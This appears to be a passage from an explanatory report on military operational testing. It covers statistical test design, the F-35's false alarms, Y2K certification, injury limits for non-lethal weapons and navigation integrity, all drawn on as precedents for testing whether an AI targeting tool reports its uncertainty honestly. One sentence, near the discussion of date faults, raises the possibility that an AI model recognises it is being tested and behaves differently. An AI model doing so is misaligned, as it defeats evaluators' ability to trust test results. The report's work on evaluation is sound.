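| Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials without a failure, 80% confidence | Trials without a failure, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 29 |
| 5% | 32 | 59 |
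| 1% | 161 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,609 | 2,995 |

At 95% confidence, the amount of failure-free testing needed to show that a system meets a maximum failure rate is about three divided by that rate. Showing that failures are rare therefore takes a very long test, and a requirement that seems only slightly stricter can multiply the cost.

*Confidence* describes the test procedure. At 95% confidence, a radio at or beyond the limit would pass at most 5% of the time. The chance that a radio which has passed is good also depends on how likely it was to be good before the test, so it need not be 95%.

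*Power* is the chance that a good radio will pass the test. It protects the program, just as confidence protects users from a bad radio. Power can be low when no failures are allowed. A radio that loses only 1% of its messages, five times better than the requirement, has a 55% chance of getting through 59 messages without a failure, so testers would wrongly reject it almost half the time. They can raise the power by running more trials and allowing a few failures.

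| Messages | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the radio loses 5% | Chance of passing if it loses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 5% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 5% | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 5% | 87% |

All three tests protect users equally well against accepting a bad radio, but a good radio is much more likely to pass the longest one. A plan should therefore state both confidence and power. DOT&E's training slides, *Design of Experiments for Test & Evaluation* (2012), list the two among the measures of a test plan's adequacy, and DOT&E's *Operational Evaluation Approach* had planners state them in the master plan.

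The Army and DOT&E disagreed over such numbers for the Joint Assault Bridge, a vehicle that lays a bridge for tanks. The Army first planned to lay and recover the bridge 40 times in operational testing, then cut this to 36 and proposed to make up the difference in developmental tests. DOT&E calculated that the operational test needed at least 65 cycles, and they settled on a minimum of 66. By the zero-failure formula, 36 perfect cycles would show at 95% confidence that the bridge fails in no more than 8.0% of cycles, while 65 would lower that limit to 4.5%. DOT&E may have used a different method.

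A similar formula works for failures over time. If failures occur at random and at a constant rate, testers need to run the system without a failure for about three times the required average time between failures to demonstrate that average at 95% confidence. For the Air Force radar's 720-hour requirement, that is about 2,160 hours, or 90 days of continuous operation by one radar, so DOT&E had reason to doubt that the requirement could be tested.

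These formulas fail if the trials are not independent. Fifty-nine messages that one soldier sends from one hilltop in an afternoon are closer to one trial than to 59, because whatever helps the first message probably helps the rest. Similarly, 300 messages from two platoons give a good estimate of how those platoons perform, but may be a poor guide to how a third with worse training would perform. Testers should therefore spread their trials across people, days and places, and count the separate units as well as the messages.

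**Measured quantities.** Testers can often run fewer trials if they record a measurement instead of a pass or fail. In DOT&E's example, testers who record only whether a sensor detected the target lose the distance at which it did so, and they can't tell a near miss from a complete failure. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of radio messages arrive within 60 seconds, testers who record only pass or fail need 29 successes in a row. If they time the messages instead, ten are enough when the times average 30 seconds with a standard deviation of 10 seconds.

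But the shortcut assumes the times follow a bell-shaped curve. In the radio exercise they would not, because most messages took seconds while a few waited four minutes for somebody to re-enter the key. A sample of ten messages could easily include only quick ones.

A result can also meet its criterion without showing that the true rate does. If 270 of the platoons' 300 messages get through, the score is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 86% to 93%. To show at 95% confidence that the true rate is above 90%, at least 279 would have to get through. A plan should specify whether the score only has to reach the criterion or the testers have to show with statistical confidence that the true rate does, because a radio that scores 91% passes under the first rule and fails under the second.

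### Varying the conditions

Soldiers will use the radio in woods and in towns, by day and by night, with and without jamming. Terrain, time of day and jamming are *factors*, and each has two *levels* here, which makes eight combinations. In a *designed experiment*, testers choose in advance which combinations to run and how often, so they can separate the effects of the factors.

With 320 messages, testers could send 40 in each of the eight combinations of light, terrain and jamming. They could compare night with day using all the messages, 160 for each, because both halves contain the same mixture of terrain and jamming. They could reuse the same 320 messages to compare woods with towns, and jamming with no jamming. If darkness cuts the success rate from 90% to 80%, this design has about a 71% chance of detecting the drop, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

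If they instead changed one factor at a time from an easy baseline, with 80 messages in each of four conditions, they would have only 80 night messages to compare with 80 day messages. The chance of detecting the same drop would fall to about 42%. They would also never test the radio at night, in a town and under jamming all at once, which may be where it fails.

DOT&E's 2017 guidebook called for a table of the conditions likely to affect performance. For each condition, planners gave the range of values, the expected effect, its priority, and whether they would vary it systematically, hold it constant or leave it uncontrolled. Filling in the table makes planners state which conditions they will not test. If the jammer is off throughout the test, for example, the result applies only to a platoon that is not being jammed.

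More trials can't make up for the wrong setting. In the bridge dispute, DOT&E and the Army's own Operational Test Command both found that Aberdeen Proving Ground was not realistic enough, and the Army moved the operational test to Fort Hood. For the second version of the P-8A, DOT&E rejected the Navy test agency's proposal for highly structured trials in small areas of sea. The two eventually agreed on a plan with a wider variety of flights and environments.

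The Department of Defense now encourages testers to run fewer trials by using earlier data. It recommends sequential testing with Bayesian methods, in which analysts start with an estimate from previous tests and update it as new results arrive. If 30 earlier failure-free trials counted in full, the radio would need only 29 more to reach 59. The earlier trials should count in full only if they were as realistic as the new ones and nobody has changed the radio since. The department therefore requires a formal process to decide which data qualify, and a further review when later hardware or software changes may have affected data already accepted.

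### From results to an answer

After a Navy test, a scoring board reviews the runs and decides whether the data are valid for operational testing, whether each run stayed close enough to the planned conditions, and how to score what happened. If a jammer broke down for an hour, the board can't count that hour's messages as jammed.

These decisions can change the result. In the radio exercise, 234 of 300 messages got through, or 78%. If the board attributed 40 of the 66 failures to operator error and excluded them, the score would rise to 234 out of 260, exactly the 90% the criterion requires. Yet the soldiers' trouble with the encryption key was the exercise's most important finding. OPTEVFOR has planners include guidance for the board in the plan, along with the method for resolving each issue, so a reader can later check whether the board followed the guidance.

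The Navy resolves an issue as satisfactory or unsatisfactory (SAT or UNSAT). It uses colour codes for early assessments, when the system may be only a prototype. Until 2003 these assessments also included a conclusion on whether the system was potentially effective and suitable. OPTEVFOR then dropped that conclusion, and its main recommendation became whether to continue development. In 2000 OPTEVFOR introduced four levels for the problems that testers find: severe, major, minor and other. Grading each problem helps testers explain why one fault made an issue unsatisfactory and ten others did not.

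Sometimes the evidence covers only part of an issue. OPTEVFOR has its planners design a "minimum but adequate" test, but acknowledges that the ships, ranges or money for it are often unavailable. Parts of the system may also be unfinished. The planners must then list the gaps as limitations. If the Army could obtain only one of the three jammers the enemy is expected to use, the testers could resolve the radio issue for that jammer and leave it open for the other two. A plain "yes" on the whole issue would hide the gap from anyone who did not read the limitations.

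Under Gilmore's memorandum, testers must base the overall verdict on whether troops can accomplish the mission with the system, not on the number of favourable answers. If the radio passes every message but lets the enemy find and shell the platoon, it is not effective, even with three favourable answers out of four. If its manuals are poor, it might still be suitable once somebody rewrites them. AFOTEC also evaluates "mission capability" separately from effectiveness and suitability.

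A verdict can also be conditional. DOT&E reported that the first version of the P-8A would be effective in searching for submarines only if the crew had precise information on where to look or the Navy added a wide-area search capability.

### A targeting system from requirement to production

The Navy's Distributed Targeting System compares images from an F/A-18E/F fighter's sensors with a database of reference images to work out the coordinates of a target on the ground. If it fails in flight, the crew may have to abandon the mission. The Navy's standard reliability issue is whether a system's reliability will support completion of its mission. For this system, the master plan required an average of at least 130 flight hours between operational mission failures.

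Reliability was already a concern in April 2011, when a decision memorandum barred the program manager from ordering a second low-rate production batch until reliability improved. The figures below come from the DoD Inspector General.

| Date | Event | Average flight hours between mission failures |
|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | Report at the end of developmental testing | 111 |
| June 2012 | Review of readiness for the operational test | 116.9 |
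| July 2012 | Program office reports reaching the requirement | 130 |
| January 2013 | OPTEVFOR's operational test report | 90.7 |

The system had met all its other tested requirements by May 2012. At the June review, the program office expected reliability to keep rising as engineers fixed faults, and it did not ask for a waiver to enter the operational test below the requirement. The Navy later defended this, saying the system was on course and reached 130 hours just 28 days after the review.

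OPTEVFOR then measured 90.7 hours, 30% below the requirement. It listed the shortfall as a deficiency with a "moderate impact" on mission accomplishment. An unreliable system would force crews to abort missions and make it harder to supply targeting coordinates during amphibious operations. The inspector general quotes this rating for the deficiency but gives none for the reliability issue as a whole.

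The average alone does not show how strong the evidence was. Suppose the average came from 10 failures in 907 flight hours. A system that truly averaged 130 hours between failures would have at least that many about one time in six, so bad luck would be a reasonable explanation. If the average came from 40 failures in 3,628 hours, the chance of at least that many would be only about 2%. Testers should therefore report the hours and the number of failures with any average time between failures.

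In April 2013, three months after the test report, the Navy approved final production. That August, OPTEVFOR listed the deficiencies the program had corrected, and reliability was not among them.

### What an unfavourable answer stops

By law, a major program must complete its initial operational test before full-rate production, as the National Academies explain, but DOT&E's report does not have to be favourable. The official who decides on production can approve a system despite serious reported shortcomings, perhaps because the old equipment is wearing out or a correction is expected.

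Before the P-8A's operational test, for example, the program manager obtained a waiver for 28 unresolved flight deficiencies, some of which affected the aircraft's main missions. The Pentagon approved final production in January 2014 despite the shortfalls DOT&E had reported. By then the program had accepted 13 aircraft, costing $2.6 billion, that could not fully perform those missions.

The consequences of missing a requirement also depended on its rank. Under the Joint Chiefs' rules at the time, missing a key performance parameter called a system's military usefulness into question and could lead to a review of the program, but missing a lower-ranked requirement did neither. Because the P-8A's submarine-hunting performance was not a key performance parameter, the Navy could agree to the waiver without asking the Joint Chiefs whether the aircraft was still worth buying.

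An unfavourable result can still have consequences if someone with authority sets them in advance. The 2011 memorandum, for example, made the targeting system's second batch conditional on better reliability. DOT&E can also refuse to approve an inadequate test. In the P-8A program, it told the Navy that it would not submit its report on the first version until they had agreed on a test plan for the second version, which was to include the postponed search capability. The Navy agreed to a more demanding plan, and full production of the first version went ahead on schedule.

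## Precedents for criteria on something other than mission performance

Test plans have long covered more than how well a system does its job. Testers have asked whether software would keep working when the date changed, how badly a weapon might injure people it was meant only to stop, and how much work a system makes for its users. They now also ask whether a system can survive a cyberattack.

These cases can help anyone drafting a new question of this kind. Suppose the Army buys an AI tool that identifies vehicles in drone video and gives its confidence in each answer. The tool might be right 90% of the time, and so score well on a measure of mission output, yet be as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. A drafter might therefore propose the issue "Will the tool report its own uncertainty honestly?" To be useful, that issue would need a criterion that testers can apply.

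### The year 2000 problem

Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so 2000 looked the same as 1900. Some would also have skipped 29 February 2000, because 2000 was a leap year and most century years are not. A program with either fault could work perfectly throughout an operational test in 1998 and then fail on a date known in advance.

On 8 December 1998, OPTEVFOR added sample critical operational issues on the year 2000 date problem to its guide, in the chapters on master plans and test plans. It withdrew them on 21 April 2000 and deleted the wording, so the amended guide records only that a "Y2K Compliance COI" had existed. The notes about the withdrawal come straight after documentation, the last of the standard suitability issues, which suggests that the Navy treated the date problem as a question of suitability. One guess, based on the guide's usual style,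 is that the issue read "Will the system process dates correctly before, during and after the change to the year 2000?"

The Pentagon's management plan for the year 2000 supplied a criterion that in effect allowed no date errors. A system and every interface through which it exchanged data with other systems had to recognise and process dates correctly, including the leap year.

Testers checked for date faults by moving the clocks forward. The Global Command and Control System, which gives commanders a shared picture of the battlefield, had been in service since August 1996 and ran at 500 sites. Route Fifty's *GCCS flunks 2000 test* (1997) reports that the system failed during a 1997 demonstration when its date passed into 2000. Another year of ordinary use would not have revealed the fault. Repeated trials help testers catch a radio that loses some of its messages, but they can find a date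 fault like this one in a single trial if they set the clock to the right date.

Route Fifty's *Pacific Fleet takes a Y2K test* (1999) describes a larger test, which the Pacific Fleet ran at sea. Sailors on the aircraft carrier *Constellation* set system clocks to midnight on 28 February 2000, when a program might skip the leap day. Four of 150 systems failed. Three of those displayed the wrong year but otherwise worked properly, so the number of failures is not enough to judge whether the ships could fight. A plan for such a test should state in advance whether displaying the wrong year counts as a system failure or only as a fault to repair.

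### Certified before testing

A clear criterion could still go unapplied. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Year 2000 Status of the Combat Control System Mark 2* (1999) describes how the Navy certified a system that controls weapons on attack submarines.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 October 1997 | Naval Sea Systems Command certifies that the system is ready for 2000 |
| May 1998 | Date on the test results for its main processor |
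| 6 November 1998 | Test plan lists date problems in three connected systems |
| 29 January 1999 | Test report finds that the system and its interfaces work |
| March 1999 | Program manager obtains the processor results, after auditors ask for them |

The command had used its own one-page checklist, which covered much less than the Pentagon's. According to the signed checklist, somebody had reviewed every interface, corrected it if necessary and verified that it worked. A year later, engineers were still repairing three of the connected systems.

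The later tests were much better. Navy laboratory staff who did not work on the program tested the system twice ashore and once on a ship, and an engineer working for the inspector general judged the date testing adequate. The submarine system was therefore ready, but the certificate had not been good evidence of it. The command had certified 127 other important systems by September 1998, and the inspector general asked the Navy to check whether they had been tested enough. The Navy's chief information officer refused, citing the command's extensive testing. The inspector general replied that including a system in a larger exercise was no substitute for testing the system itself.

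This dispute became known because Congress had ordered the inspector general to audit a selection of certified systems. Without the audit, the Pentagon's database would have listed the submarine system as compliant from the start. When a program office certifies its own compliance with a criterion, someone outside the office needs to ask for the test results.

GAO reported in June 1999 that several parts of the Defense Department divided responsibility for the wider effort. The services tested whether their systems worked together, the regional and functional commands ran exercises to check that they could still carry out their missions, and the Secretary of Defense's office coordinated the work. That office also ran some tests in areas that cut across the services, such as logistics and personnel.

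GAO found that Space Command had rehearsed its evaluation and followed 16 of the 21 key processes in the Joint Chiefs' guidance. But it had not documented whether most of its intelligence test cases met their exit criteria, the conditions for counting a test as successfully finished. Without that record, the criteria were of little use to decision-makers.

A system that failed a date test went back for repair and another test. Because some faults might remain, the Pentagon also required a contingency plan for every mission-critical system and wanted users to try out or otherwise validate these plans by 30 June 1999. One of its intelligence systems failed briefly when 2000 arrived. Deputy Secretary of Defense John Hamre said a backup had met all the high-priority military requirements.

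### Making hidden faults appear

Moving a clock forward is one way of deliberately changing conditions to expose problems. OPTEVFOR warned its planners that normal operation might not reveal interference between pieces of equipment. To find it, they might have to switch equipment on and off, run it in different modes and vary the power supply. For a remotely detonated mine that a swimmer attaches to a ship's hull, the guide called for a safety test that considered whether the mine could go off too early or by accident, a risk that a run of successful attacks would reveal little about.

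A very reliable system may not break down during a test, so testers sometimes have to introduce faults to learn whether sailors can repair it. The Navy did this by inserting faulty parts and watching the crew find and replace them. Planners had to list these parts in the master plan early because the developer needed time to provide them. Any test of rare but important errors also needs a way to produce them. If the plan doesn't include money for this, the testers may not see any.

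*Operational Suitability Guide* (Rodriguez, 1990), a handbook for DOT&E staff, uses the example of a system with four critical technical characteristics: availability, processing time, room for growth and undetected message error rate. The last measures how often the system accepts corrupted messages as good. If the system detects an error, it can request the message again, but if it doesn't, a commander may unknowingly act on false information.

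The required values for that system were in a classified appendix. To measure undetected errors, testers must compare every message received with the one sent, since the system's own log omits errors it did not detect. If the requirement were that fewer than one message in a million contain an undetected error, showing this with 95% confidence would take about three million messages without one. An automated bench test could provide that many, but a ten-day field exercise with two platoons could not.

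An AI tool's confident mistakes resemble these undetected errors because the user sees nothing wrong, and testers can find the problem only if they know the right answer from another source. But a message system should almost never accept a corrupted message, while even a well-calibrated AI tool will sometimes be wrong when it reports high confidence. If it reports 90% confidence in each of 100 answers, about ten should be wrong.

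### Limits on injury

A non-lethal weapon, such as a rubber bullet, has to stop people without doing them lasting harm. The Department of Defense states that forces use such weapons to minimise deaths and permanent injuries, but cannot eliminate the risk. The criterion has to be an acceptable probability of injury, because no weapon could meet a requirement for zero injuries.

*Risk of Significant Injury Parameters for Non-Lethal Weapons Solutions*, from DSIAC, a Pentagon-sponsored technical information centre, describes the risk of significant injury as a measure of how likely a weapon is to cause irreversible injury. A permanent injury is physical damage that permanently impairs how the body functions and restricts the person's employment or other activities for life. The Pentagon also grades injuries by the level of medical care needed to reverse them. With these definitions, two doctors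 who examine the same bruise or broken rib can reach the same score, which they could not do if the requirement said only that the weapon should be "safe".

Developers have to find a dose strong enough to work but within the limit on injury. Suppose they are choosing the speed of a rubber bullet. The figures below are invented.

| Speed | People it stops | People it permanently injures |
|---|---|---|
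| 60 metres per second | 70% | 0.2% |
| 80 metres per second | 90% | 0.8% |
| 100 metres per second | 97% | 6% |

If the requirement is to stop at least 85% of people and permanently injure no more than 1%, only the middle speed passes. A program that measured only how many people the bullet stopped would choose the highest speed. As with the submarine's distress buoy, each criterion prevents the developer from meeting the other in a useless or dangerous way.

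Developers cannot test the injury limit directly. By the formula for failure-free trials, showing with 95% confidence that a bullet permanently injures no more than 1% of people would require shooting 299 people without permanently injuring any of them. Developers have to estimate the risk from indirect evidence, which can introduce errors that a direct count would avoid.

The Department of Defense responded to this problem in Instruction 3200.19 by creating two safeguards. An independent Human Effects Review Board ensures that programs use appropriate scientific methods to determine a weapon's effects on people. A separate scale, the human effects readiness level, grades how complete and mature the evidence is. A buyer could therefore see that a weapon's low estimated risk of injury rests on incomplete or immature evidence, which a risk score alone would not show.

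DSIAC describes this work as a required element for fielding a non-lethal weapon, so a program that exceeds its limit has to change the weapon or persuade somebody to accept a higher risk. But a requirement works only if programs cannot bypass it. Before the Pentagon adopted the injury scale, it had fielded many non-lethal weapons with shortened testing to meet urgent needs. For commercial products, officials could rely on the contractor's data instead of running their own tests. This left commanders unsure how much risk the weapons posed to the people they targeted and to bystanders.

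OPTEVFOR normally treated safety as a suitability issue, but usually made it part of effectiveness when safety was a main reason for developing the system, as with life-support equipment. By the same reasoning, honest reporting of uncertainty might be a suitability issue for a tool that drafts routine paperwork, but an effectiveness issue for one whose sole purpose is to estimate for a commander how likely a vehicle is to be hostile.

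### Workload and trust

Current Pentagon rules require suitability measures to cover user workload and trust, but defining failure on those measures is harder. The Navy's older approach to human factors shows why. Its operational test force, OPTEVFOR, suggested the test question "Will the man and machine interface of the ... be adequate?" Randomly selected users filled in a questionnaire during the effectiveness tests, and the test director judged their answers in light of operational experience.

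A table in OPTEVFOR's model plan sets required values for reliability (more than 750 hours between mission failures), repair time (less than an hour) and availability (more than 97%). Other values, such as the required probability of detection, are marked as missing, for the Chief of Naval Operations to provide. The table has no row for human factors or safety, so values for these are not even marked as missing.

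In the same plan's made-up results from an early test, testers have fully resolved only four issues, all favourably: tactics, compatibility, human factors and safety. None of these has a required value. Reliability, repair and availability do, and they are only partly resolved. One invented example proves little about real tests, but the same thing could happen in them because a test director can judge the controls adequate within a few days by talking to a satisfied crew, while demonstrating 750 hours between failures takes far longer.

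Users' answers also depend on who they are and what they expect. OPTEVFOR warned of a "Golden Crew", a test crew with more skill or experience than the people who will use the system. It reminded commanding officers that enthusiasm for new equipment can be high, especially if the old equipment gave trouble. It also told questionnaire respondents to rely on their own experience and ignore what others had told them. A crew that has waited years for a new system may report trusting it before learning when it fails.

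A trust questionnaire can show whether people are willing to use a tool, which matters because soldiers won't use even a good one if they distrust it. Testers can also give the questionnaire before and after users see the tool make mistakes, to find out whether those mistakes change their opinions. But the questionnaire measures users' beliefs about the tool, which may be false.

Suppose users of the vehicle-identification tool see 100 correct answers and 20 wrong ones during an exercise, and accept 90 of the correct answers and 18 of the wrong ones. They accepted 90% of each, so they were no more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. If the testers had only asked users how much they trusted the tool, they would have taken the high scores as a good result. A plan that includes a trust questionnaire should also have data collectors record which answers users accepted and whether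 those answers were right.

Rodriguez warned DOT&E's reviewers that programs concentrate on effectiveness early on and later find suitability problems that significantly reduce what the system can do. By then, changing a display or retraining users may cost much more than it would have at the start.

### How a concern becomes a working criterion

The table compares these cases with an issue about whether an AI tool reports its uncertainty honestly.

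| | Date faults | Injury from non-lethal weapons | Workload and trust | Honesty about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as failing | Handling a date wrongly | Too high a risk of permanent injury | Left largely to judgment | Stated confidence that does not match how often the tool is right |
| How testers find out | Move the clock forward | Estimate from indirect evidence | Ask and observe users | Give the tool cases whose answers they know |
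| Required value | No date errors | A limit for the weapon | None in the Navy's model plan | The drafter would have to propose one |
| Outside check | Audits that Congress ordered | An independent review board | The operational test agency | The operational test agency, if the plan includes the issue |
| Result of failing | Repair and another test | A change to the weapon, or a decision to accept more risk | A deficiency in the test report | Someone with authority would have to decide |

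The date criterion was the easiest to apply because everyone agreed on the right answer and one well-chosen trial could expose the fault. Testers would also agree on the right answers for an honesty criterion if they used video of vehicles they had already identified. But one trial could not expose dishonesty, since a single confident mistake is compatible with honest reporting. The honesty criterion and the injury limit both concern a tendency that appears only over many cases, so both need a rate, a margin of error and an agreed definition of what to count.

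Testers of date faults knew to test midnight on 31 December 1999, but there is no equivalent known condition for testing a tool's honesty. A tool might report its uncertainty well in daylight and badly in fog, or well for tanks and badly for a vehicle it has never seen. The drafter has to choose which conditions to test, and the tool may fail in one that was left out. Testers of date faults could also assume that the software would respond to a false date as it would to the real one, whereas an AI model might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

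The year 2000 problem also had a deadline that no program manager could postpone, and the Navy could drop its sample issues less than four months after the deadline. A question about honesty would have no such end date, because the tool's confidence might become more or less reliable each time the developer retrained it. The master plan would therefore need to specify which updates require another test.

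A drafter could borrow most from the rules on non-lethal weapons, in which the Pentagon turned the general aim of limiting injury into a defined injury, a probability, a grade for the quality of the evidence and a board outside the program. Without these, a critical operational issue about honesty would probably be handled like human factors in the Navy's model plan, where users fill in a questionnaire and the test director decides whether the answers are good enough.

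## Precedents for testing what a system says about itself

Some military equipment already has to report on its own condition or accuracy. An aircraft's built-in test reports faults, a satellite navigation receiver calculates how far off its position might be, and a targeting system can attach an expected error to its coordinates. Testers can check these reports against the truth, and they would have to do the same for an AI tool that gives its confidence in each answer.

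### Built-in test

Built-in test is hardware and software that checks equipment from the inside, for example by sending a known signal through a radio and measuring what comes out. The results help a crew decide whether to fly and maintainers decide which part to replace.

Engineers judge a built-in test mainly by three measures. The *fault detection rate* is the share of real faults it reports. The *fault isolation rate* is the share of detected faults it traces to the right part, or to a small group of parts that includes it. The *false alarm rate* is how often it reports a fault that does not exist.

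The detection rate depends on which faults engineers count. Suppose an aircraft develops 100 faults in a year, and its built-in test can detect 80 of them and reports 76 to the crew. The detection rate is 95% if engineers count only detectable faults and 76% if they count all faults. The share of faults that the test can detect, here 80%, is its *coverage*. The F-35 fighter program required a detection rate of 98% for detectable failures but set no requirement for coverage.

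Engineers can count false alarms per flight hour, per test or as a share of all alarms. A sample test plan entry in Rodriguez's handbook uses the share, limiting false alarms to 2% of all reported failures, or 0.1% when the built-in test runs twice. Repeating a test removes false alarms with a momentary cause, such as a voltage spike, but a software error that causes a false alarm the first time will probably cause it again. Similarly, an AI tool asked the same question twice may repeat a mistake with equal confidence.

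Rodriguez also gives the example of a missile with a go/no-go test. The test has to show whether a fault is in the missile or its launcher, because a crew that cannot tell may lose the mission or need more maintenance support.

### The F-35's false alarms

The F-35's diagnostic system monitors nearly everything on the aircraft. It sends fault codes to the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), the network that squadrons use to plan and record maintenance. The table gives the program office's preliminary figures for aircraft in Block 3, the newest configuration at the time.

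| Measure | Required | Six months to June 2015 | Six months to April 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable failures that the system detected | 98% | 85% | 93% |
| Electronic faults traced to one replaceable part | 90% | 72% | 42% |
| Other faults traced to one replaceable part | 70% | 79% | 86% |
| Flight hours between false alarms | 50 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Flight hours between false alarms critical to flight safety | 450 | 170 | 437 |
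| False alarms for each valid maintenance event | None set | 1,079 | 19 |

These aircraft flew 6,111 hours in the later period, so they produced about 12,200 false alarms. There were 19 false alarms for each valid maintenance event, so a maintainer who dismissed every alarm would have been right about 95% of the time.

Some of the other figures are weaker evidence. The figure of 437 hours between safety-critical false alarms is based on about 14 alarms. A system that exactly met the requirement would have produced between 13 and 14, so the small shortfall could easily be chance. The ratio of 1,079 to one is based on only about seven valid maintenance events.

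The recorded false alarm rate was also too low. The program counted a false alarm only if a maintainer signed off a work order stating that the problem had not occurred. Supervisors who recognised a familiar false alarm regularly saved time by cancelling the code without opening a work order, so these alarms were not counted. Testers of an AI tool would have the same problem if they counted only the warnings that users reported. They should check every warning in the tool's log themselves.

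The false alarms continued into the formal operational test, which ended in 2023. In *Declassified Pentagon F-35 study details reliability, security woes for America's costliest weapon*, Capaccio reported one false alarm per hour, still 50 times the permitted rate. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, had obtained a redacted copy of the test report through a freedom of information request.

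According to a passage quoted in POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions*, the program had added software filters before the test to stop false alarms from generating work orders. New aircraft software and hardware kept producing new false alarms, and the filters did not keep up. A filter can also hide a real fault, so testers need to count missed faults with the filter on. A correction to an AI tool's confidence scores could similarly become outdated if the developer based it on data from one version and then released another.

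Maintainers often reran built-in tests to see whether a fault code was real, or asked the contractor's engineers. DOT&E (2024) found that those engineers had extra information that helped them tell which codes required action. The squadrons therefore depended on the contractor for daily operations, and nobody knew how well that would work in a war. When the system identified the wrong part as faulty, a unit could remove a good part, wait for a replacement and then find that the fault was still there.

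False alarms were only one of several reasons maintainers mistrusted ALIS. One page might show a panel as installed while another showed it as removed. In surveys about particular maintenance tasks, 29% of responses reported that ALIS had crashed or failed. All three operational test squadrons tracked important details of their aircraft by hand, each in its own way. The surveys do not measure how much each problem contributed to the mistrust.

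A test can also hide what a false alarm would do in combat. During a missile trial in August 2016, the cockpit display indicated a guidance failure. Control room staff checked the conditions for the shot and told the pilot to fire anyway. A pilot in combat would have no control room to ask. Testers should therefore record what users would have done based on the system's report alone.

Despite the false alarms, the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, a month after the test report, according to DOT&E. Capaccio calls the approval largely symbolic because Lockheed Martin was already building aircraft at that pace. To see how other programs handled built-in test, a drafter can start with the annual reports from 2000 to 2025 on DOT&E's website.

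### Navigation integrity

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the travel times of radio signals. The atmosphere delays the signals, buildings reflect them and a satellite's clock can drift, so the calculated position is never exact. *Accuracy* describes how close the calculated position usually is to the true one. *Integrity* describes how much a user can rely on the system to warn them when the position is too inaccurate to use.

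A system can be accurate without having enough integrity. In 2006, pilots could use satellite guidance to descend to 250 feet above a runway, but regulators had not yet certified it down to 200 feet, the usual limit for the older radio-beam system. Aviation Today's *Ground Based Augmentation* (2006) describes the accuracy as already good enough and attributes the lack of certification to doubts about integrity, availability and continuity (whether the service would last through the whole approach).

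Engineers describe integrity with four terms:

- The *alert limit* is the largest error that the operation can tolerate.
- The *protection level* is the receiver's own upper bound on its error. The actual error should exceed it only with a very small, stated probability.
- The *time to alert* is the longest permitted delay between the error becoming too large and the warning reaching the user.
- *Hazardously misleading information* is a position whose error exceeds the alert limit without a warning in time.

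The International Civil Aviation Organization sets the values for civil aviation. For an approach down to 200 feet, the alert limit is 40 metres horizontally and between 10 and 35 metres vertically, depending on the system. The time to alert is six seconds. The probability of an integrity failure must not exceed two in ten million per approach.

The receiver can't measure its actual error, so it compares the protection level with the alert limit. The invented cases below use a vertical alert limit of 35 metres.

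| Actual error | Protection level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 16 m | The crew continues the approach safely |
| 4 m | 43 m | The receiver gives a warning and the crew breaks off, although the position was good |
| 20 m | 16 m | The protection level is wrong, but the error is still tolerable |
| 50 m | 16 m | The crew continues with hazardously misleading information |

The case with the 20-metre error is especially useful to testers because it shows that the receiver's bound has failed, and such failures should be more common than dangerous ones. Testers of an AI tool could similarly look for confident mistakes about parked lorries as well as hostile tanks, although the tool might behave differently with each.

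To calculate a protection level, the receiver uses the satellites in view to estimate the standard deviation of its error, then multiplies it by 5.33. If the errors follow a normal distribution, only about one in ten million is more than 5.33 standard deviations from zero. A standard deviation of three metres gives a protection level of 16 metres, and one of eight metres gives 43.

Real errors may not follow the curve so far from the centre, where there are hardly any data. Engineers compensate by using a larger standard deviation than they would calculate from the ordinary errors. The wider curve also covers the large errors they have seen, but they still have to assume that it covers rarer ones.

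### Why trials cannot show one in ten million

The zero-failure formula requires about 30 million approaches without a failure to show at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in ten million. One aircraft flying an approach every 20 minutes, day and night, would take more than 1,100 years. A hundred aircraft would take more than 11 years, but their approaches would not be independent because they would use the same satellites and fly through the same solar storms. A major software change might also require restarting the test.

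Engineers instead divide the risk into parts they can measure. Suppose a satellite fault large enough to be dangerous affects one approach in 10,000, and a monitor misses one such fault in 1,000. The chance of an undetected fault on any given approach is then one in ten million. Operating records provide evidence for the first figure. To check the second, testers can feed about 3,000 simulated faults into the monitor and see whether it catches them all. Engineers repeat the analysis for every other kind of fault and add up the risks.

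This method works only if engineers have thought of every important fault and the simulated faults resemble real ones. The monitor must also not become more likely to miss a fault when that fault is more likely to occur. If solar storms both cause faults and make the monitor more likely to miss them, multiplying the average fault rate by the average miss rate makes the system look safer than it is.

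A satellite navigation receiver can check its measurements for errors on its own. It needs four satellites to work out its three position coordinates and its clock error. With a fifth, it can check whether all the measurements agree, and so detect an error without knowing its true position. With a sixth, it can usually identify a faulty satellite and ignore it.

In 1994 engineers from Stanford University used satellite navigation and small radio transmitters near the runway to land a Boeing 737 automatically 110 times. The receiver on the aircraft, not equipment on the ground, determined whether the position was safe to use. The engineers calculated through analysis and simulation that the chance of an integrity failure was less than one in a billion. The 110 landings alone could show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate was below about 2.7%, so the one-in-a-billion claim depended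 on the analysis and simulation.

The public test record of the Joint Precision Approach and Landing System (JPALS), which guides military aircraft onto ships, contains little about integrity. The Navy tested the interim version, Block 0, with F-35s aboard the USS *Wasp* and the USS *Lincoln* in 2018, but DOT&E's account of those tests gives no protection levels, alert limits or failure probabilities. The later Block 1 version was to provide the accuracy, integrity and continuity needed for automatic landings on aircraft carriers.

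DOT&E later found Block 0 operationally effective and suitable for early use by F-35Bs on amphibious assault ships. That finding covered a simpler version with a one-way data link, so it does not show that JPALS met the integrity requirement for automatic landing. Someone drafting an issue about an AI tool should require testers to publish the tool's stated confidence, the measured errors and the number of cases, so that readers can judge whether the confidence was justified.

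### Reported and actual target location error

A soldier can find a target's coordinates by measuring their own position and the direction and distance to the target. *Target location error* is the distance between the resulting coordinates and the target's actual position. A targeting device may report its expected error as a 90% radius, meaning that a circle of that radius around the coordinates should contain the target nine times in ten.

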